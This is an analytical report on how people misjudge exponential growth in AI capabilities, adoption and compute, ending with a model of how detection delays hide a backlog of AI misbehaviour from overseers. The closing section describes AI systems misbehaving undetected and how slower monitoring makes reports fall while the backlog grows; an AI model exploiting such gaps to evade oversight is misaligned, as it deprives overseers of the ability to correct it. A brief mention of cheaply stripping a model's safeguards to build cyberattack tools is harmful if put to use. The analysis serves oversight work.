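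In another study, Meikle expected the public to predict slower progress than AI experts had, but found the opposite. The public's median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the public's median date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the experts had answered four to eight years earlier.

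The fourth study resembles the second finding of the 2024 paper. In it, 802 people chose how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Some compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle then projected each person's answers 50 years ahead. Someone who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose 50% improvement a year would read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

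On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed with such statements slightly less when the comparison was with humans (4.29) than when it was with chimpanzees (4.54). Among the 318 who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the gap was wider (4.31 against 4.89). But all four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so "reject" is too strong a word for the typical response. People also chose their starting points and growth rates after learning which species they were comparing, so the two groups may have judged rather different statements. And someone who doubts that 50% growth will continue for 50 years hasn't made an arithmetic mistake.

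In the sixth study, 909 people read that the number of jobs done or assisted by computers would grow by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. They rated the claim that computers would do or assist with essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. As Meikle had predicted, they agreed less with the claim about 2055 than with the one about 4516. But it is reasonable to think that something is more likely to happen within 2,500 years than within 40.

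The instructions also contained a stock-flow error. At 50% growth, the total would reach 112,500 jobs in 2020, but participants read that it would rise by another 112,500. The date given for covering all 125 million American jobs was also wrong. Starting from 50,000 jobs in 2018, growth of 50% a year would reach that total by about 2038.

People in this study agreed more with pleasant predictions than with unpleasant ones (4.09 versus 3.48), but the growth rate didn't change that gap. Meikle's studies are therefore reasonable evidence that people don't know what AI can do and are reluctant to believe bad news about it, but much weaker evidence that misjudged compounding is the reason.

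### Contests to predict test scores

Forecasting contests involve people who know more about AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% at the time. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

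The MATH result probably isn't a case of exponential growth bias, although it looks like one. The new record came out on the day of the deadline and raised the best score from about 7% in a single step. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters had also allowed for compounding. They expected the score to nearly double in the first year and to pass 50% by 2025, which means it would have to grow by more than half in each of the other three years. They failed to foresee a jump that nobody could have calculated from a growth rate.

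Steinhardt entered predictions for the second year and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast and the MMLU result was slightly above. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. The professionals from the first contest again predicted much too low a score on MMLU. Two questions can't establish much, but the improvement fits the earlier finding that quick feedback helps people predict growth.

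A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts 24.6%. For one of the four, whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

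The same forecasters expected too much from climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. A general tendency to underestimate growth would have made these forecasts too low, so the forecasters seem to have been wrong about AI in particular.

By 2025, people who followed AI closely were predicting AI systems' test scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in an AI career, made predictions for the end of that year.

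| What they predicted | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
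| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest underestimate was for revenue, and it came from a wrong starting point and a wrong growth rate. Revenue can compound in a way that test scores can't, because scores stop at 100%, but this doesn't explain the error, since the forecast was for only one year ahead and a yearly growth factor has no time to compound in one year. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date, and the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point, so the old figure accounts for roughly two fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

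### Predictions that came too soon

Some well-known predictions expected AI to advance faster than it did. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions and counted four as misses. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website picks the most publicized predictions, so their low success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

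Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. Advances that the company heads expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress.

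If that is right, the heads of AI laboratories aren't making the error one would expect from this report's topic. Their commercial reasons to promise fast progress might outweigh any growth bias, and they see unreleased models months before anyone else.

### Predicting when AI will match people

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are harder to score, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show whose judgment is reliable.

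They also describe surveys of researchers who publish on AI. In the most recent large one, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by adoption alone. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. It seems unlikely that many respondents got their dates by extending a growth curve.

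The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now collects expert forecasts regularly so that researchers can score them later. In August and September 2025, it asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts responded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives their median forecast as a 60% chance by 2040. A constant chance of about 6% a year would compound to 60% over 15 years. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow.

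An early result doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. But it is one of several surprises in the same direction.

In spring 2026, LEAP's experts still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than many people in the industry do. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on almost all desk work at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

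In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

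None of them blamed a mistake about compounding. Patel's post, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Still, the direction of these changes is informative, because a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If revisions nearly always move the date earlier, the forecaster is probably underrating something. Sarma and colleagues find a shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, though some individuals have moved their dates later. But all these forecasters saw the same news, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

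### Why surprise is not enough

People who underestimated AI may have expected a trend to end, worked from old figures, or been right about something else. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville thought AI was close to doing so. The earlier judgment came from a belief that language models might be the wrong kind of tool for forecasting, so better arithmetic would not have changed it.

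The size of that surprise is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving.

Other forecasters may be right about a different measure. The economist Ege Erdil expects benchmark scores to keep rising but thinks they are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most jobs. In a debate in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found some support for this distinction in an older set of forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators, including economic ones. But the researcher questioned whether all those indicators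 had much to do with AI. One was the speed of supercomputers, which scientists use mostly for other work.

One could test for growth bias by asking people how fast they expect something to grow and how large they expect it to become. If the size falls short of what their own growth rate implies, they have either miscalculated or expect the growth to slow. One could then show them the calculation. People who had miscalculated should change their answer, and people who expected a slowdown should keep it and say when they expect the slowdown.

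LEAP's survey from spring 2026 comes close to the first part of this test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. When the survey began on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. Panellists predicted what the record would be at the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The two middle columns below extend each group's forecast for 2026, the first by continued doubling and the second in a straight line.

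| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, by doubling | Eight hours, by straight line | The group's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | end of 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

All three groups predicted a later date for eight-hour tasks than their own short-term growth rate would give if it continued. The superforecasters' date is consistent with ignoring compounding, but also with compounding correctly and expecting progress to slow a little.

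The experts' date is later than a straight-line projection would give, and the public's is much later. Even ignoring compounding altogether can't produce errors that large. Many experts must therefore have expected a marked slowdown or answered the two questions without comparing them. The figures are group medians, so they can't show how any one person reasoned, but they suggest that growth bias is at most part of the explanation.

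The experts' short-term forecast had no obvious flaw. It implied a doubling time of about seven months, at the slow end of the estimates reported at the time. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. That one model provided most of a year's expected progress, as had happened with MATH in 2022.

### Lines, curves and scales

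The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly 14 points a year since March 2023, and for much of that time the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling. If both trends continued, with task length doubling every four months, they would look like this:

| Years from now | Index | Task length, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 1× |
| 1 | 188 | 8× |
| 2 | 202 | 64× |
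| 3 | 216 | 512× |

Each doubling of task length would then correspond to a rise of about 4.7 index points, or seven points if the doubling time were six months. The index behaves like the logarithm of task length, which rises in a straight line when task length doubles at a steady rate.

Someone who assumes linear growth would therefore predict the index perfectly. But if they saw task length grow eightfold in one year, they would expect it to reach 22 times its original length by the end of the third year, whereas growth at the same exponential rate would make it 512 times as long.

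A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so even steady progress in AI makes it rise quickly in the middle of its range and then level off. Someone who sees a score flatten near the top might conclude that AI is reaching a limit, when the test only lacks harder questions.

None of these scales is the true one. A model that can do a task eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as useful, and an index point has no meaning outside the index. The better scale for an overseer is the one that matches the decision. Someone planning how to check AI's work needs to know how long the tasks are, because a person may have to review all of that work, so the doubling matters more to them than the straight line.

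### How far can one extend a trend?

The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser argued for extrapolation in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Schrittwieser compared people who dismissed AI because it still made mistakes with people who dismissed COVID-19 while case numbers were low, and extended METR's trend to predict that AI would work on its own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

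Whether that prediction came true depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Schrittwieser used the length of task that models complete half the time. At an 80% success rate, the record was still just over three hours in May 2026.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that the apparently exponential trend in METR's data was really an S-curve about to level off. On the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend.

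The new models were strong evidence against a plateau at the time, but they couldn't rule out an S-curve that levels off later. The example also doesn't show blindness to exponential growth, since the researchers fitted curves to the data and predicted that the growth would stop. They misjudged whether the trend would continue, which is a different error from failing to see where a continuing trend leads.

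Another objection is that AI's exponential growth is confined to a narrow domain and can't be extended to intelligence in general, as a sceptic argues in Age of Transformation's *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*. METR's measure does cover only software tasks. But the forecasting contests show that AI has also improved quickly in mathematics and cybersecurity, so the objection is weaker than it once was.

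Forecasters have found it hard to do better than extending the current trend. The individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better overall than a simple formula that continued each trend, though the formula benefited from questions about things that barely changed. In the 2025 survey, forecasters badly underestimated AI's cybersecurity score, and Epoch AI thinks one reason was that many of them reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. The formula should be least reliable when a balancing loop starts to slow the growth or a reinforcing loop speeds it up.

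### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

AI research could contain such a reinforcing loop, in which better AI does more of the research that makes AI better. If the loop became strong enough, the capabilities index would bend upwards, and the doubling time for task length would shrink.

Experts disagree about how strong the loop would be. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) introduces a pilot study of that disagreement. Some people think automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic, and test results on AI's research skills haven't settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of LEAP's panel on the same subject.

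Google DeepMind gave differing accounts in late 2026 of how much AI contributed to its progress. In October, as Decrypt reported, the company said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one new model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and investment in its organisation. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

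Both statements could be true. Progress might have slowed as improvements got harder to find, and AI's help may have kept it steady. The index would then show no acceleration. The help may also have grown between October and November. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, but an outsider can't check either statement.

Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which was above the earlier trend. One high score could be chance, and it would take several more to show that the trend has steepened. If it has, people who compound correctly will still guess too low, because they will be using last year's growth rate.

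## How could these errors distort judgments about the spread of AI?

AI's effect on the world depends on how many people and companies use it, as well as on what the best model can do. News about the spread of AI is mostly about flows, such as sign-ups, chip sales and model releases. Someone who judges stocks, the totals that have built up over time, by these flows could think that AI use is falling when it is still growing, or that a new limit has removed something whose growth it has only slowed.

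### When sign-ups slow down

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread along an S-curve. It assumes that a fixed number of people, M, will eventually adopt the product. In each period, some of those who haven't adopted it yet do so, either on their own initiative or because others have:

new users = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here N is the number of users so far, p is the chance that a non-user adopts the product unprompted, and q is the strength of imitation. Imitation is the reinforcing loop, and the shrinking number of non-users is the balancing loop. New adoptions peak when N/M, the share of the market that has adopted, reaches 1/2 − p/(2q), which is just under half if imitation is strong. When p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, and new adoptions peak at exactly half.

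The table shows a market of 100 million people, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year.

| Year | New users that year (millions) | Users at end of year (millions) | Growth in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 7 | 136% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 19 | 56% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 38 | 36% |
| 8 | 11.5 | 61 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 81 | 12% |
| 12 | 4.7 | 92 | 5% |

Percentage growth falls from the start, even while the number of people joining each year is still rising. New adoptions peak in year 8 and have fallen by 59% by year 12, but the product then has 1.5 times as many users as in year 8. Users never leave in this model, but they do in real markets, and a count of sign-ups alone can't show those departures.

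Most people would probably not mistake slower growth for decline if they saw all the data. Only about 15% of the students in Cronin and colleagues' study drew the number of people in a store as falling when entries fell but still exceeded exits. But those students could see both flows, while someone who reads that sign-ups are down doesn't see how many users are leaving. Whether regulators make this mistake about AI has to be inferred from such experiments.

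### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users. If the first figure dates from November 2023, ChatGPT gained about 30 million users a month over the first 23 months and about 34 million a month over the next 12, while its monthly growth rate fell from 9.5% to 3.5%. Readers could therefore see either a steep fall or a slight rise, depending on whether a chart showed the growth rate or the number of users added each month.

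Intermediate figures complicate this picture. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million weekly users for the end of March 2025. CTV News reports that the number reached 900 million in late February 2026, and The Information reports that it was close to 1 billion on July 28.

| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Net additions a month (millions) | Growth a month |
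|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Mar 2025 | 100 to 500 | 24 | 10% |
| Mar to Oct 2025 | 500 to 800 | 48 | 8% |
| Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | 800 to 900 | 21 | 2.5% |
| Feb to Jul 2026 | 900 to about 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Jul to Sep 2026 | about 1,000 to 1,200 | 97 | 9% |

It's hard to believe that user additions became five times as large in August. OpenAI may have changed what it was counting, since the September figure was for weekly users "in all", which could include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT. The finding that additions held up over the past year depends on that figure. Without it, additions fell by more than half after October 2025. Even then, ChatGPT was still spreading, gaining nearly 200 million users in ten months.

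The Information also reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion users seven months after OpenAI's target date, which puts the target around the end of 2025. If users had kept growing by 8% a month, ChatGPT would have had about 990 million by the end of 2025. If it had instead added a constant 48 million a month, it would have had about 940 million. OpenAI therefore seems to have set the target by extending an exponential trend just as the trend was ending, although it may have chosen a billion because it is a round number. People who have learned not to underestimate exponential growth can still wrongly assume that it will continue.

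CTV News mentions increased competition as a reason for the delay. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to a rival is still using AI, so one company's slowdown is weak evidence of a slowdown in AI use overall.

User numbers are also a poor measure of how much people depend on AI, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. When OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 weekly users.

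User numbers can miss much of AI's spread. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software sent and received 200 million tokens (small chunks of text) a minute in 2023, 6 billion in October 2025, and more than 15 billion by the time ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. From October 2025 to that point, this traffic grew 2.5-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by an eighth.

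### Halving the inflow

A government worried about how fast AI is spreading might limit the supply of computing power. Suppose 100 units are installed, and each year companies retire a tenth of the stock and add 50 units. The government then cuts additions to 25 a year.

In the first year, 10 units retire and 25 arrive, so the stock rises from 100 to 115. It keeps rising toward 250 units, the level at which the tenth that retires each year would equal the 25 that arrive. After t years, the stock is 250 − 150 × 0.9^t.

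| Yearly additions | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 140 | 264 | 361 | 500 |
| 25 | 115 | 161 | 198 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 90 | 59 | 35 | 0 |

Someone using the correlation heuristic would expect halving additions to make the stock fall. The stock would fall only if the government cut additions below 10, and even if additions stopped completely, it would take six and a half years to halve.

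With the limit, there are 161 units after five years instead of 264, so it would also be wrong to call the limit useless just because the stock is still rising. People may overlook this reduction too, because they tend to underestimate the benefit of slowing exponential growth, an error called mitigation bias.

### What a limit on chip sales would leave in place

The real stock of AI chips is growing much faster than the one in the example. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, about 4 million of them in the last quarter. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2026, the total would reach about 49 million by the end of 2026, with 10 million sold in the last quarter.

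That is a rough projection. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that one large supplier, Broadcom, doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Suppose that all sales of AI chips stopped at the end of 2026. At the same growth rate, companies would have bought another 73 million in 2027, so the halt would keep out more chips than companies already had. When a stock grows this fast, limiting new purchases matters a great deal, and so does acting a year earlier.

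But many of the 49 million chips already sold would not be running yet. If installation takes one quarter, about 39 million would be running on the day of the halt; if it takes two, about 31 million. Running capacity would therefore grow by 25% to 57% after sales stopped. An official who overlooked the supply line, as many players in the ordering games did, might conclude that the halt had failed or that companies were cheating.

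The lower figure may be more accurate. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and Epoch AI reports that it took only weeks by late that year. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which would lengthen the delay between a recorded sale and a chip in use.

Retirements would take longer to have much effect on the number of AI chips in use. The chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact lifetime is controversial. Most of the current stock is under two years old, so if chips last six years, most of it would keep running into the 2030s.

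American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, likewise reduce an inflow without removing the chips already there. Smugglers also evade the controls, and Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so counting only those sources would have missed about a fifth of the total.

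### Data centres under construction

Chips need buildings and electricity, which have a longer supply line. BloombergNEF analyst Lloyd Arnold reported that more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. That figure includes data centres for purposes other than AI. For comparison, the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts.

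Individual sites also have much of their growth still to come. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity in November 2026 and should have 1,925 by 2028. A ban on building data centres at new sites would not stop that expansion.

But planned capacity is easy to overestimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that schedules slip and plans change, citing a Microsoft site in Wisconsin where the builders paused work on the second phase in January 2025. Operating data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of the power they could. Epoch AI's list is also incomplete, covering an estimated 46% of the world's running AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

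A data centre can't do AI work without chips. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on construction and land. If chip sales were halted, the buildings in progress could still go up, but many would be left without chips once those already sold had been installed.

### Stopping new training runs

Different limits act on different flows.

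| Measure | What changes at once | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to chip sales | Nobody can order more computing power | Chips already sold, including those awaiting installation |
| Ban on new data centres | Developers start no new sites | Sites in operation or under construction |
| Halt to new training runs | Laboratories start no new models | Existing models and their users, and all chips and chip orders |
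| Ban on releasing weights | No new models become public | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

Halting chip sales would not by itself stop new models because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can train them on a fixed amount of computing power. Halting training would stop new models, but existing ones could still spread, and laboratories could use the chips freed from training to serve more users.

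Chips would also keep arriving during a halt to training. If the stock grew from 49 to 122 million H100 equivalents during a one-year halt, laboratories could resume training with about two and a half times as much hardware. Companies might order fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, so the build-up would probably be smaller. But a government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to consider the chips as well as the training runs.

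### Released weights

Unlike chips, copies of model weights don't wear out over time. Two US congressional committees examined this problem for Chinese models in a joint report, which is direct evidence of what some officials say they believe.

In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen think the models could be worse, because a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed", and built into other products without anyone disclosing where it came from.

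The chairmen understand that ending purchases doesn't remove what buyers have already installed. Their foreword is evidence against assuming that officials overlook accumulation, although the chairmen wrote it after a seven-month investigation and with a costly precedent in mind. It doesn't show whether other legislators see the problem the same way, or how the chairmen would judge an unfamiliar stock from a chart.

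Their comparison covers two stocks. The stock of copies has almost no outflow, but the stock of products that run on Chinese models has one, because a company can replace the model in its product. The chairmen say this can take months of work, which is much less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

The committees' recommendations mostly concern products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans could reduce use even though the copies would remain. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help officials measure a stock they now have to guess at. A ban on future downloads would neither reduce use of the existing copies nor help officials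 measure the stock.

### Does access mean dependence?

The committees chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), their report describes an Airbnb assistant that uses Alibaba's Qwen models and handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. That figure doesn't establish that Airbnb depends heavily on Chinese models, because 80,000 exchanges may be a small share of everything it does with AI. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Airbnb says its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on models from the United States. Case studies of three companies also can't show how common the use of Chinese models is across the economy.

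Download counts would not show how many copies of a model are in use, because someone may download one and never run it, or download it once and install it on a thousand machines.

Companies also have good reasons to replace models quickly. The best closed models keep improving, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only four months behind them. A model that was worth using a year ago may have few users today. Counting every company that ever adopted a model would greatly overstate how many still depend on it, because that total does not subtract the outflow of companies that have stopped using it.

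Fast replacement doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on China, however. A company that replaces each Qwen model with the next one always runs a Chinese model. To know whether dependence is growing, officials would need to know what companies switch to as well as how often they switch.

Replacement also does little about misuse. According to the committees' report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Even if businesses switched to a better model as soon as one came out, an attacker could keep using an old copy for as long as the flaws it can exploit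 remain unfixed.

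## What does delayed detection hide about AI misbehaviour?

Overseers can count AI misbehaviour only after someone has found it, and what they find this month may have happened last week or last year. The detection delay is the time between a misbehaviour and its discovery by someone who can act on it. The undetected backlog is the misbehaviour that nobody has found yet.

### A model of the backlog

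Suppose a company's AI systems misbehave r times a month. Its overseers find a share 1/T of the backlog each month, where T is the mean detection delay in months, and they report each case as soon as they find it. If B is the backlog, then:

change in B per month = r − B/T

The backlog (B) stops changing when discoveries (B/T) equal new misbehaviour (r), which happens when B = rT (Little's law again). With 100 new cases a month and a mean delay (T) of 12 months, the backlog is 1,200 cases, and overseers find 100 a month, as many as occur. They would also find 100 a month if the mean delay were one month and the backlog were 100, so they can't infer the size of the backlog from the number of discoveries alone.

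As people use AI more, the amount of misbehaviour probably grows too. If r grows at a steady rate g, the backlog ends up growing at the same rate, so its change per month is gB. Substituting this into the equation gives:

B = rT / (1 + gT)

discoveries = r / (1 + gT)

Here g is the continuous growth rate, 0.69 divided by the doubling time. If misbehaviour doubles every six months, g is about 1.39 a year. With a mean delay of six months, gT is 0.69, and discoveries are 1/1.69, or 59%, of the misbehaviour now occurring. With a mean delay of a year, the share falls to 42%.

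The table shows a month in which 100 cases occur, again with a doubling time of six months.

| Mean detection delay | Cases found that month | Cases found if every delay is the same length | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| 3 months | 74 | 71 | 223 |
| 6 months | 59 | 50 | 354 |
| 12 months | 42 | 25 | 503 |
| 24 months | 27 | 6 | 636 |

The second and last columns use the formulas above, which assume an exponential delay. The third column assumes a fixed delay, so this month's discoveries are the misbehaviour of T months ago. The two assumptions give similar results for short delays but very different results for long ones. The doubling time is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast AI misbehaviour is growing.

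Discoveries undercount misbehaviour in all these cases, but they still double every six months, as the misbehaviour does. An overseer can therefore estimate the growth rate correctly from discoveries while growth and delay both stay steady. But if misbehaviour stops growing at 100 cases a month when the mean delay is 12 months, overseers will be finding 42 cases a month at that point and 79 a year later, an increase of 88%, although misbehaviour has not changed.

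### Reports that move the wrong way

Suppose misbehaviour has been steady at 100 cases a month for a long time, with a mean delay of 12 months. The next table shows the number of reports per month after each of three changes, with the backlog in brackets.

| Months after the change | Overseers detect twice as fast | Cause of the misbehaviour removed | Overseers detect half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
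| Just before | 100 (1,200) | 100 (1,200) | 100 (1,200) |
| 0 | 200 (1,200) | 100 (1,200) | 50 (1,200) |
| 3 | 161 (964) | 78 (935) | 56 (1,341) |
| 6 | 137 (821) | 61 (728) | 61 (1,465) |
| 12 | 114 (681) | 37 (441) | 70 (1,672) |
| 24 | 102 (611) | 14 (162) | 82 (1,959) |

If better monitoring halves the delay while the systems misbehave as often as before, reports double at once, because overseers now find a sixth of the backlog each month instead of a twelfth. Reports then fall gradually back to 100 as the backlog shrinks to half its old size. A minister who saw only the reports might mistakenly think that misbehaviour had doubled just after the government paid for better monitoring, and then fallen.

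Reports continue long after engineers remove the cause. A year later, overseers still find 37 cases a month, all from before the repair. Someone who expected reports to stop might conclude that the repair had failed and order another. The students in the T-shirt game overcorrected in much the same way. Sorting the reports by the date of the misbehaviour would show that none of it happened after the repair.

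Slower detection is the most dangerous of the three changes because it looks like success. Reports halve while the backlog grows towards 2,400. Detection could slow if models became harder to monitor, or if the number of people checking them didn't keep up with their use. A regulator that rewarded companies for having few reports would give them a reason to look less hard for misbehaviour.

No experiment has tested whether AI overseers would misread counts like these. Overseers see less than the students in the department store task did, but they can ask when each case happened.

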